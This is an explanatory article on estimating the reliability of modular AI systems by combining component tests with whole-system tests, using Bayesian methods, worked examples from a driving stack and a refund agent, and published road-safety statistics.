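# Combining tests of parts and tests of the whole to estimate the reliability of modular AI systems

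## Why is it not enough to test only the whole system, or only its parts?

Most AI systems in practical use consist of several modules, which are parts that have their own inputs and outputs and that engineers can test alone. Different teams, and sometimes different companies, build these modules separately. A self-driving car has software modules that detect objects, predict where they will go and choose a path. An assistant that books travel has a language model, a search tool, a store of past conversations and usually some filter over its actions. Reliability assessment means estimating how often the assembled system will fail in use. People who do this for AI systems usually have many test results for single modules and few for the assembled system.

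Component-level evidence comes from testing one module by itself. System-level evidence comes from testing or using the assembled system and judging its final outcome. Either kind alone is seldom enough to support a claim of very high reliability. System-level evidence falls short mainly because the claim would require too many tests to be practical, and component-level evidence because it doesn't show how modules interact.

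### Two example systems

A driving stack is the chain of software that turns sensor readings into steering and braking. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its front end. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect data, detection algorithms look for vehicles and pedestrians in both streams, and a localisation stage merges the detections to place each object on the road. Later in the chain, a prediction module estimates where the objects will move and a planning module picks a path. To test the detector alone, engineers run it on a few thousand recorded images in which people have marked every pedestrian, and count the misses. To test the planner alone, they give it a perfect description of a scene and inspect the path it returns. To test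 the whole system, they drive the car through a town, or past a dummy on a closed track, and record whether it hits anything.

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to use to finish a task. Suppose a shop uses one to handle refunds. The model reads the customer's message, a retrieval module finds the order and the refund policy, a payment tool moves the money, and a checker approves or blocks each payment before it goes through. The shop can test the retrieval module on a thousand queries with known answers, and the checker on payments that staff have already sorted into proper and improper. To test the whole system, the shop gives the agent a complete customer case and a copy of the database. It then scores the agent only on whether the database shows that the right sum went to the right customer, regardless of the steps the agent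 took.

### Reliability, demands and structure

Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the usual definition of reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended functions under expected conditions. They stress that a reliability figure depends on the definition of failure, the period of time, and the environment. The natural measure of time differs between levels of a system, and may be the number of calls for an algorithm but the number of miles for a car.

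A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a task or an obstacle. If p is the probability of failure on a demand, reliability per demand is R = 1 − p. Driving has no obvious unit of demand, so analysts often treat each mile as one.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands that the system meets in real use. If demand type d turns up with probability π(d) and the system fails on it with probability f(d), then

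p = Σ π(d) f(d),

where the sum runs over all types of demand. Say the refund agent fails on 1% of ordinary requests and on 20% of requests from customers with two open orders. While 5% of customers have two open orders, it fails on just under 2% of requests. After a holiday sale the share rises to 30%, and the agent now fails on 6.7%. Nobody has touched the software.

The structure function φ(x₁, …, xₘ) gives the state of the system from the states of its modules. Here xᵢ is 1 if module i works on a demand and 0 if it fails, and φ is 1 if the system works and 0 if it does not. A series system works only if every module works. A redundant system works if at least one, or a stated number, of several modules doing the same job works. If rᵢ is the reliability of module i, the formulas are as follows.

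| Arrangement | Structure function | Reliability when failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Series | φ = x₁x₂…xₘ | R = r₁r₂…rₘ |
| Redundant, at least one of m must work | φ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₘ) | R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₘ) |
| Redundant, at least k of m must work | φ = 1 if x₁ + … + xₘ ≥ k, otherwise 0 | R = sum over j from k to m of C(m, j) rʲ(1 − r)ᵐ⁻ʲ, if all modules have reliability r |

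Module failures are independent if learning that one module failed on a demand does not change the probability that another failed on it. If failures are independent, five modules in series that each work 99% of the time make a system that works 95.1% of the time. Two redundant modules at 99% reach 99.99%, and three modules of which at least two must work reach 99.97%.

Real systems do not always fit one row of the table. In the refund agent, the model and the checker are redundant against improper payments, because one goes out only if the model proposes it and the checker approves it. For proper payments they are in series, since both must work correctly for the payment to go out. A stricter checker therefore stops more improper payments but also blocks more proper ones.

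### How test results change an estimate

Bayesian inference represents an assessor's beliefs about an unknown failure probability as a probability distribution. Let p be the probability that the car's detector misses a pedestrian. The prior is the distribution of p before the test. Suppose engineers who know older detectors think that p is about 1%, but are far from sure. A convenient way to express this belief is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 99) has a mean of 1% and carries about as much weight as experience from 100 demands.

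The engineers now show the detector 900 pedestrians and it misses four. The likelihood is the probability of that result for each possible value of p, and it is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁸⁹⁶. Bayes' theorem multiplies prior by likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of p after the test:

Beta(1 + 4, 99 + 896) = Beta(5, 995).

The posterior mean is 0.5%, slightly above the observed 4 failures in 900 demands (0.44%) because the prior raises it. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 1 for the prior. In general, k failures in n demands update a Beta(a, b) prior to Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

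Here the prior supplied information equivalent to 100 of the 1,000 demands, so it did not affect the result much. If the engineers had run only 20 tests, it would have supplied 100 of 120. Expensive systems tend to get similarly few whole-system tests, so the result can depend heavily on the prior.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Consider the simplest favourable outcome, a run of tests with no failure at all. If the true failure probability is p and each demand is an independent draw from the operational profile, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e⁻ᵖⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure probability of p or worse chooses a small number α and asks that so poor a system should pass with probability at most α. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ ≤ α and taking logarithms gives

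n ≥ −ln(α)/p.

At a confidence level of 1 − α = 95%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/p demands without a failure to support a failure probability of p. That is 300 demands for a probability of one in a hundred and 3 million for one in a million.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that 95% confidence in a bound means that, if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this good would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of meeting the bound. Only a posterior can give that probability, so it depends on a prior. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the two calculations differ by a single demand, which may be one reason people confuse them.

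Good systems also often fail the test. A system whose true failure probability is a third of the target has only a 37% chance of completing 3/p demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability must be about 28 times lower than the target.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to cars. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in motor vehicle crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and α = 0.05, the formula requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. This is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers would take 8.8 billion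 miles, or some 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are far more frequent, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made this argument about software such as aircraft flight control, decades before self-driving cars. A common target for such software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also considered running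 several separately written versions of the software and multiplying their failure probabilities. That calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and confirming this at such low failure rates would take roughly as much testing as the scheme was meant to avoid.

In Littlewood and Strigini's Bayesian analysis, someone who starts with no particular opinion about a system and sees it run for t hours without failing should give about even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. The beta-binomial model reproduces this result. With a uniform prior, after n demands without failure, the probability that the next n will also be free of failure is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is slightly over one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify moderate trust in the system over the next thousand hours, but very little over the next million.

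### Obstacles other than the number of tests

Testing a whole car would be difficult even with enough time and money, because the most important failures can injure people. Developers therefore use a trained driver who takes over when there is danger. Afterwards, as Kalra and Paddock describe, they analyse what the car would have done without the takeover, so any crash they count this way is one they judge would have happened. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the number of takeovers per mile instead, because it is a misleading indicator of safety and firms that compete on it have a reason to improve it even if that makes the car worse.

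Ordinary car parts are easier to test than a car in city traffic, whose operating conditions nobody can fully list. Kalra and Paddock give the example of curtain air bags, whose makers measure inflation time and fill capacity over a range of temperatures and add laboratory crash tests. This works because an air bag is fairly simple and engineers can recreate its operating conditions in a laboratory.

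Rare conditions greatly increase the number of demands needed for testing. If a condition occurs on one demand in 10,000, a tester who wants 3,000 failure-free demands under that condition will need about 30 million demands from ordinary use. The tester can stage the condition instead, but only if they know about it, and they then have to argue that the staged version resembles the real one.

Software also changes while the evidence accumulates. Strictly, n clean demands support a claim only about the version that met them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a company that observes a fatal failure in testing has to redesign the car, which may make the earlier fatality data obsolete just when they become informative. Improvements raise the same problem in a milder form. Engineers expect a retrained detector to be better than the old one, but they still have to test whether it is. The zero-failure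 formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which no longer describes a trial in which the detector changed.

### Can carmakers shorten the road test?

The same formula appears in ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise when a driving function misjudges a situation although nothing in it has broken. One example in the standard is an automatic emergency brake, which can cause a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. The standard divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between such collisions under human drivers. It uses this average to derive the highest acceptable rate of harm, A_H. The car must then drive a distance of −ln(α)/A_H without a single false braking. If it brakes falsely before the end, it fails, and the makers may not keep driving to collect a better average.

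Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, collected ten ways to cut this distance and rated them on four criteria:

- quantifiability, meaning whether one can calculate how much driving the approach saves;
- threats to validity, meaning the errors that the approach could bring into the safety argument;
- missing links, meaning data, proofs or methods that nobody has yet supplied;
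- black-box compatibility, meaning whether a tester can use it without seeing inside the system.

The ratings are the team's own judgement, as they emphasise, and Continental's driving-automation company funded the work.

The crudest way to shorten the test distance is to ask for less confidence. The standard's example uses 67%, and by the formula, raising that to 99% multiplies the distance by a little over four (the team gives 4.6, which fits a starting point of 63%). The effect of lowering confidence is easy to calculate, but the choice is hard to defend without a good justification. Another approach is sequential testing, in which the tester reviews evidence as it arrives and stops once there is enough. This helps when a few failures occur, because the tester need not start again from zero, but it saves no distance in practice when there are none. At α = 1%, the usual form of the test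 requires less distance than the standard only if the tester accepts a greater than roughly 92% chance of rejecting a system that truly meets the stricter target.

The approach closest to testing parts splits the hazardous event into a chain. The emergency brake fires falsely only if the software first predicts a collision that is not coming and the decision logic then acts on that prediction. So

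rate of false braking = rate of false predictions × probability that a false prediction triggers the brake.

False predictions may occur much more often than false brakings, in which case a tester can estimate their rate from far less driving. If the two factors have error allowances α₁ and α₂, the product holds with confidence of at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂), so two estimates at 97.5% support a combined claim at 95%. But estimating the second factor well from road tests takes extra driving, and engineers would like to use recordings from an earlier generation of cars instead. They would have to show that false predictions on the old recordings resemble those on the new car, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct for a difference.

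The other approaches have comparable problems. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to near misses and extrapolates to collisions. In published studies it has needed much less driving than a plain hypothesis test, but the estimate depends on which measure of nearness the analyst picks. Replaying recorded drives through new software works well as long as the sensors and their mounting positions stay the same. Researchers widely support scenario-based testing, which puts the car through a catalogue of staged or simulated situations, but they haven't agreed on how to convert scenarios into miles or when a catalogue is complete. Exploiting redundancy requires analysing the system's inner workings. An informative prior from earlier models can shorten the test, but Betschinske and colleagues caution that even small changes in architecture or functionality can shift a system's behaviour enough to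 make the old knowledge unrepresentative.

They found that every approach had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Even if scenario testing matures, developers will probably still need some road data to check whether the catalogue of scenarios covers what happens in traffic.

### What driverless mileage can now measure

Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in the zero-failure calculation. It drove about 50 million of those miles from April to June. The 2016 report concerned proof before release, and Waymo gathered most of its evidence while it was already carrying passengers, so its mileage does not refute the report.

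Waymo's detailed published figures for the first 220.6 million miles, up to March 2026, compare its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The rates are crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

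The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 50 expected at the benchmark rate. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, so the exact rate is uncertain by more than a factor of ten. Even at the top of that range, the rate is well below the benchmark.

These are a company's figures about its own product, though they draw on crash reports that federal rules require. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, sorted those reports itself. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer of them per mile than among human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The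 reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, and a single death raises the distance needed for 95% confidence from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national rate is also the wrong benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. The cities in the comparison have no significant snow, so the record cannot support a claim about winter driving in Minnesota.

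The figures also pool all software versions. Waymo acknowledges that splitting them would weaken the statistics. By a rough calculation, a version that had driven only the latest 50 million miles would have 11 or 12 serious-injury crashes at the benchmark rate, enough to reveal a large improvement. At the national death rate, only about half a death would be expected over the same distance, so a car no safer than the average driver would probably have none. Waymo uses the crash record to check a judgement it makes before each release from other evidence, including tests of the vehicle, its driving behaviour and its operations.

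### What each kind of test misses

A module under test receives inputs that a tester chose, but in the assembled system it receives the previous module's output. A planner that has passed every test on tidy, hand-labelled scenes may never have been tested on an object that the detector picks up, loses and picks up again within a second. Pan and colleagues call an error primary when it comes from the module's own limitations and propagated when faulty input triggers it. In their example, a noisy camera image causes a missed detection, which causes a localisation error further along.

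Some failures occur even when every module passes its component tests. Suppose the refund agent's retrieval module returns last year's refund policy, which matches the query. The model applies that policy correctly, and the checker approves the payment after comparing it with the same document. The customer gets the wrong sum, although all three modules would pass their tests.

It is also hard to predict a system's outcomes from its component scores. At 25 miles an hour, a detector that processes ten images a second will process 1,440 per mile. If it errs on one image in a thousand, it errs more than once a mile, while Waymo's cars have an injury crash less than once in a million miles. So nearly all such errors would have to be harmless, either because the next image corrects them or because the missed object was nowhere near the car's path. The rare harmful ones might be long runs of errors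 on one unusual pedestrian, which an average over images can hide completely. Hong and colleagues observe that researchers have many metrics for single algorithms, none of them universal, whereas a simple event rate is enough for most purposes at the system level.

System tests measure outcomes accurately but tell engineers little about their causes. Waymo's breakdown by crash type is about as detailed as outcome data can get. Its cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 predicted by the benchmark, and 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 139 predicted. These counts show that the advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, but not whether this is due to late detection, poor prediction, abrupt planning or people driving into the back of a stationary taxi. With only three serious crashes to divide among half a dozen modules, engineers cannot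 estimate how much each module contributes to them.

Even a complete log of errors would leave some of this open because, as Pan and colleagues point out, downstream errors are not labeled as primary or propagated. Joint Bayesian models can combine results from tests of parts and of the whole, but they need some account of how the two levels connect, and little public data shows this. Most published data come from only one level, such as camera and laser recordings for testing perception modules, or California's reports of takeovers in complete vehicles. These come from different cars on different roads, so comparing them does not reveal how often an error in one stage caused an error in the next.

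## How does Bayesian inference combine tests of parts with tests of the whole?

The structure function makes the system's reliability a function of its modules' reliabilities, so a test of the assembled system is also evidence about each module. In a joint Bayesian analysis, the module reliabilities are the only unknowns, and the analyst updates the estimates of them using all the module and system tests together.

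### One model for both levels

If the shop's refund agent serves only customers who are owed money and its payment tool never fails, the agent is a series system of three modules: retrieval, language model and checker. The shop tests each module by itself on 100 demands. Retrieval fails twice, the language model four times and the checker three times.

Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the reliabilities of retrieval, model and checker. The likelihood of the module results is

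r₁⁹⁸(1 − r₁)² × r₂⁹⁶(1 − r₂)⁴ × r₃⁹⁷(1 − r₃)³.

With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(99, 3), Beta(97, 5) and Beta(98, 4). If the modules fail independently, the reliability of the system is R = r₁r₂r₃. Before the shop has run the assembled agent, R has a mean of about 0.887, the product of the three posterior means, and a standard deviation of about 0.031.

Now the shop runs 20 complete customer cases and the agent gets 18 right. The likelihood of that result is R¹⁸(1 − R)², and since R = r₁r₂r₃, it equals

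(r₁r₂r₃)¹⁸(1 − r₁r₂r₃)².

The system tests add no new unknown. To get the joint posterior of r₁, r₂ and r₃, the shop multiplies the priors, the module likelihood and the system likelihood, then rescales the product so that it integrates to one. For a system with a different structure, it replaces r₁r₂r₃ with that structure's reliability formula. In *Bayesian Reliability*, Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) write out the same likelihood for a series system with 10, 9 and 4 tests of its components and 12 tests of the whole.

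The recomputed system reliability has a mean of about 0.889 and a standard deviation of about 0.028. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.83 to 0.94.

| | Failures in module tests | Mean after module tests | Mean after system tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2 of 100 | 97.06% | 97.12% |
| Language model | 4 of 100 | 95.10% | 95.19% |
| Checker | 3 of 100 | 96.08% | 96.16% |
| Whole agent | – | 88.7% | 88.9% |

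The system tests changed the estimate of R little because they were few and agreed with the module tests, which predicted 2.3 failures in 20 cases. The module tests alone give a posterior for R that is almost the same as Beta(94, 12), the posterior that would result from a uniform prior on R and 104 system tests. So each set of three module tests, one per module, gave about as much information about R as one system test. This equivalence depends entirely on the assumption that the agent fails only when a module fails, and that the modules fail independently at the rates seen in their own tests.

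The uniform priors do little harm with 100 tests per module, but they would matter a lot with many modules and few tests. This is because priors on the modules imply a prior on the whole system, called the induced prior, which can be far more pessimistic than anyone intended.

### What a system test reveals about each module

When the agent handles a case correctly, all three modules must have worked, so each one gains a success. If a case fails and nobody investigates it, the shop knows that at least one module failed, but not which.

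When a system test fails, the joint posterior attributes the failure to the modules in proportion to their expected failure rates, given the module tests. Suppose the first system test fails. The probability that the language model failed on that case is its expected failure rate divided by the system's, 0.049/0.113, or 43%. The probability is 35% for the checker and 26% for retrieval. These add up to slightly more than 100% because two modules can fail on the same case.

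After that one unexplained failure, the model's mean reliability would drop from 95.1% to 94.7%, the checker's from 96.1% to 95.8%, and retrieval's from 97.1% to 96.8%. A success would raise each of them slightly. In the actual run, the 18 successes raised the estimates slightly more than the 2 failures lowered them, which is why every module in the table gained a little.

An unexplained failure also makes the estimates of the modules' reliability depend on each other. Before the system tests, learning that the checker was better than expected would not have changed the shop's estimate of the model's reliability. Afterwards, it would lower that estimate a little, because the model would then be more likely to have caused those two failures. The joint posterior is therefore no longer three separate beta distributions, and the shop needs a computer to work with it.

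### A procedure for programming it

Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers, recommends a simple simulation that the statistician Donald Rubin described in 1984. For the refund agent it goes as follows:

1. Draw r₁ from Beta(99, 3), r₂ from Beta(97, 5) and r₃ from Beta(98, 4).
2. Multiply them to get R.
3. Simulate 20 system tests by drawing a number of successes from a binomial distribution with 20 trials and success probability R.
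4. If the simulated number is 18, the result that the shop observed, keep the draw. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat until there are enough draws, then compute the mean and spread of those kept.

The fourth step keeps a value of R with probability equal to the likelihood of the real result under that value, so the kept draws are an exact sample from the posterior. In this example the program keeps about 26% of its draws, so 100,000 draws leave about 26,000, which is enough to estimate the mean to within a few ten-thousandths.

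Botts keeps only R, but keeping r₁, r₂ and r₃ as well would give the updated module estimates from the same run. The joint posterior updates these estimates even when the system fails for an unknown reason. Botts writes that the module posteriors cannot be updated in that case, which is true of the simple rule for beta distributions because that rule requires knowing which module caused the failure.

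If all 20 system tests had succeeded, the shop would not need to simulate test results. Every module would have worked 20 more times, so the shop could add 20 successes to each beta distribution and multiply the means, which gives 0.905.

In the published version of the article, Botts timed the procedure on simulated systems of 10 to 50 modules and found that running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of modules. But the trial was easy. Each module had a prior mean reliability of 0.9995 and each system passed both of its tests, so the program could keep nearly every draw. With 2,000 system tests, fewer than one draw in a hundred would match the observed count exactly. A programmer can avoid discarding draws by weighting each one by its likelihood when computing averages. For 18 passes in 20 tests, the weight is R¹⁸(1 − R)².

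### From approximations to Markov chains

A product of beta variables does not have a beta distribution, and its exact distribution is very awkward to work with. Before computers were fast enough for the full calculation, many analysts therefore replaced it with the beta distribution that had the same mean and variance. This works well for the refund agent. Updating Beta(94, 12) with 18 successes and 2 failures gives Beta(112, 14), whose mean of 0.889 and standard deviation of 0.028 match the full calculation to three decimals. But the shortcut carries information only from the modules to the system, so the module estimates stay the same even if the system tests go badly.

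*Incorporating Component and System Test Data into the Same Assessment*, an article in the journal *Operations Research* in 1976, pointed out that classical statistics could not use both sets of data, except in trivial cases, when system tests provide no information on individual components. Its Bayesian procedure for pass/fail tests used a relation between the test data and the moments of the prior and posterior. The refund agent shows how moments can help. Let mₖ be the mean of Rᵏ after the module tests. Expanding (1 − R)² gives

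E[R | 18 of 20] = (m₁₉ − 2m₂₀ + m₂₁)/(m₁₈ − 2m₁₉ + m₂₀).

Each mₖ is a product of three beta moments, which have a simple formula, so a pocket calculator is enough to confirm the figure of 0.889. With many system failures, the sums become long and involve subtracting nearly equal numbers, which makes them sensitive to rounding error.

In the 1990s statisticians began to use Markov chain Monte Carlo for such problems, a family of methods that sample from a posterior without needing a formula for it. The common Metropolis version starts from any set of module reliabilities and proposes a small random change to one of them. The program computes the product of the priors and likelihoods before and after the change. If the change raises the product, the program accepts it. If the change lowers the product, for example to 70% of its old value, the program accepts it with probability 0.7 and otherwise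 keeps the old value. It then moves on to the next module. After a warm-up period, the values it visits form a sample from the joint posterior.

The method works with almost any system structure and any form of data. Johnson, Graves, Hamada and Reese used it in a 2003 model that combined pass/fail tests from every level of a system. In 2004, Hamada, Martz and colleagues extended this work to fault trees, which are diagrams of how basic faults combine into a system failure, in *A Fully Bayesian Approach*. Their analysis automatically uses data about the top of the tree to update the estimates for the lower levels. It requires the higher-level data to be statistically independent of the rest, a condition that real test programmes often fail to meet.

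### The Los Alamos examples

Much of this work comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, whose statisticians often have to assess systems that nobody can test whole in any numbers. Wilson, Graves and colleagues (2006), in *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment*, review the methods. One of their examples is a series system of three components that age, for which they simulated four very different sets of data:

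| Tested | Data |
|---|---|
| Component 1 | 200 pass/fail tests at ages from 0 to 20 years, with 9 failures, 6 of them at age 20 |
| Component 2 | 25 lifetimes: 8 ended in failure after 14.1 to 33.5 years, and 17 components were still working when observation stopped at 20 or 40 years |
| Component 3 | 10 measurements of wear, and 80 lifetimes, of which 78 were still running at 20 years |
| Whole system | 75 pass/fail tests at ages from 0 to 20 years, with 1 failure at age 0 and 3 at age 20 |

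Wilson and colleagues choose a model for each component that suits its data. For component 1, they use a logistic regression, which lets the chance of success change with age. For component 2, they use a Weibull distribution of lifetimes, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall with age. For component 3, they assume that each unit wears at a different rate and fails when its wear reaches a critical level. Each model gives the probability that its component works at age t. The product of the three probabilities is the reliability of the system at that age, and it enters the likelihood of the 75 system tests. They then multiply all the likelihoods and priors, as the shop did, and sample from the result.

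In the posterior, component 2 caused most of the unreliability at early ages, and the other two became bigger concerns later. The 75 system tests alone could not have shown this, since they recorded only four failures and no causes. For AI modules too, the evidence need not be pass/fail counts, and reliability can depend on a measured condition. The shop could let the reliability of its language model vary with the length of the customer's message, just as component 1's reliability varies with age.

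A second example has 20 lifetimes for each of three components and 10 for the whole system. Wilson and colleagues found that the posterior for the system was less variable than that for any component, so the component tests had helped. They add that even 20 more system tests would be expected to help more than the 60 component tests did. They report no calculation for this, and it can't be right on average within their own model. The shortest of three lifetimes, one from each component, is the lifetime that a series system built from those components would have had. Twenty lifetimes per component therefore contain all the information from 20 system tests, and more. The remark makes sense if joining the components can create new failures, but the model in that example had no term for them.

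### When the cause of a failure is partly known

Engineers usually learn something from a failed system test. The shop's logs might show that retrieval returned the right policy, and leave open whether the model or the checker was at fault. Wilson and colleagues describe a likelihood for such cases, which Anderson-Cook and colleagues devised in 2005. For each system test, the analyst sorts the modules into those known to have worked (C₁), those known to have failed (C₂), and a group in which at least one failed (C₃). If pₖ is the probability that module k works in that test, the test contributes

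∏ₖ∈C₁ pₖ × ∏ₖ∈C₂ (1 − pₖ) × (1 − ∏ₖ∈C₃ pₖ),

where the analyst leaves out the factor for any empty group. A module about which the test revealed nothing belongs to no group and has no effect.

For a failure of the refund agent, the contribution depends on what the shop has found out:

- If it knows nothing about the cause, all three modules are in C₃ and the contribution is 1 − r₁r₂r₃.
- If it knows that retrieval worked, the contribution is r₁(1 − r₂r₃). The probability that the model was at fault rises from 43% to 57%.
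- If it knows that the model failed and that the other two worked, the contribution is r₁(1 − r₂)r₃.

Diagnosing every failure improves the reliability estimates for the modules a lot, but barely improves the estimate for the system. If the shop investigates its two failures and finds that the model caused one and the checker the other, the standard deviation of R is 0.0277, compared with 0.0279 if it leaves both unexplained. The shop needs the investigation if it wants to know what to repair, but gains almost nothing from it if it only wants to know how often the agent fails.

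Anderson-Cook and colleagues applied the likelihood to a real two-component subsystem. Its data are proprietary, so the published graphs have rescaled axes. The system's engineers had previously fitted a logistic regression to the full-system tests alone. Adding measurements of whether the components met their specifications greatly reduced the uncertainty for older systems, because the measurements existed for those ages.

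### One run, one contribution

A logged run of the complete agent yields a system result and three module results. The module outcomes determine the outcome of the run, so the system result adds no information once the shop has entered the module results. Entering the run in both the system row and the module rows would count the same evidence twice. Graves, Hamada and colleagues (2008), in *Using simultaneous higher-level and partial lower-level data in reliability assessments*, call it a mistake to treat such results as independent.

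With the 20 diagnosed cases, the correct calculation adds 20 successes to retrieval, and 19 successes and one failure to each of the model and the checker. If the shop also multiplies by R¹⁸(1 − R)², it counts those cases twice, as though it had run 40, and gets a standard deviation of 0.026 instead of 0.028. The error is small here only because most of the evidence comes from separate module tests. If the logged runs were all the shop had, counting them twice would shrink the standard deviation by about 30%. Developers of language-model agents risk this error because they often get their module results by scoring the steps of complete runs.

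Jackson and Mosleh (2012), in *Downwards inference*, call data sets overlapping if they come from the same system at the same time, and warn that methods built for separate data can lose information as well as infer it wrongly. A redundant system shows how both happen. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian if either its camera detector or its lidar detector works, with reliabilities r₁ and r₂. On one run the log shows that the camera missed the pedestrian, yet the system detected them. So the lidar must have worked, and the correct contribution is (1 − r₁)r₂. Entering a camera failure and a system success separately gives

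(1 − r₁) × [1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)].

This gives the camera partial credit for a success in which it had no part, and gives the lidar less credit than it earned.

To avoid both errors, give each run a single factor in the likelihood, equal to the probability of everything observed on it. Jackson and Mosleh (2016), in *Bayesian inference with overlapping data*, extended their approach to uncertain evidence. AI developers will often need this extension, because a hurried person or another language model may have labeled which step of a run went wrong.

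### Tests of unequal quality

The joint likelihood assumes that a module fails at the same rate in its own tests as it does inside the system, but module tests are often harsher or gentler than real use. In 2005, Reese, Hamada and Robinson published a model for pass/fail data from several levels of a system and different types of test. It accounts for differences between the types of test, so even tests under conditions harsher than normal use can improve the estimate for normal use. The shop would need a similar model if it had tested its checker on the most devious fraud attempts.

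Another difficulty is that such collections are not random samples. Wilson and colleagues describe inspectors who wanted to know how many items in a manufactured population had a certain feature. They inspected a random sample, along with other items that were convenient to inspect. The analysts added an unknown for how much more likely an item with the feature was to be in the convenience sample, and estimated it together with the other unknowns. The data were not enough to determine even the direction of the bias. Still, using both samples gave a more precise answer than using the random sample alone, without assuming that the convenience sample was unbiased. Wilson and colleagues advise against a strong prior on the amount of bias, because it is hard to relate that number to what people know about how the items were chosen.

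Tests of an earlier version need similar care. Wilson and Fronczyk give an invented example of a bomb that had failed 3 of 17 earlier tests under only partly realistic conditions. They count those 17 tests as 7, with the same proportion of failures. If the shop's previous language model failed on 6 of 200 demands, and the shop thinks a quarter of that experience carries over to the new model, it can add 48.5 successes and 1.5 failures to the prior. The fraction is a judgement, and Wilson and Fronczyk recommend repeating the analysis with other reasonable priors to see how much the answer changes.

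Data on one module can also help estimate the reliability of others of the same type. Wilson and colleagues analysed a Los Alamos supercomputer made of 48 very similar computers, all of which had to keep running for a job to finish. They gave each computer its own failure rate but assumed that all 48 rates came from a common distribution, which they estimated from the data. The estimate for a computer with little history therefore draws on data from the others. Computer 21 failed considerably more often than the rest, and it turned out to differ in both structure and use. The same method would suit similar modules in an AI system, such as a dozen search tools built on the same code.

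### Systems that do not follow the structure exactly

In the series model, any module failure causes a system failure, and the system never fails without one. Hardware can come close to this, but AI systems often do not. For example, if retrieval returns last year's refund policy and the rules have not changed since, the customer still gets the right refund.

A Bayesian network replaces the strict rule with probabilities. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it. Wilson and colleagues reran their example of the three ageing components with a Bayesian network. They set the probability that the system works to 0.9 when all three components work, 0.4 when only the first has failed, 0.3 when only the second has failed and 0.5 when only the third has failed. The reliability of the system is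 then a weighted sum over all combinations of working and failed components. This sum replaces the simple product in the likelihood, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

Wilson and colleagues chose these probabilities for the illustration. An analyst can give them priors instead, but needs data to estimate them. Ordinary module tests and unlogged system tests do not provide such data, because neither shows both a module's failure and the outcome of the same run. The shop could get these data from logged runs, or by deliberately giving the model wrong documents and observing the result. The probabilities would still describe only whether the system succeeds despite a module's error, not how a retrieval error makes a later error by the model more likely.

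### Choosing the next test

The joint posterior can also help decide which modules to test further, because it shows how much each one contributes to the uncertainty about R. In the refund agent, the language model accounts for about 42% of the variance, the checker for 33% and retrieval for 25%. The language model contributes most because it failed most often in the same number of tests, which leaves its failure rate the least certain.

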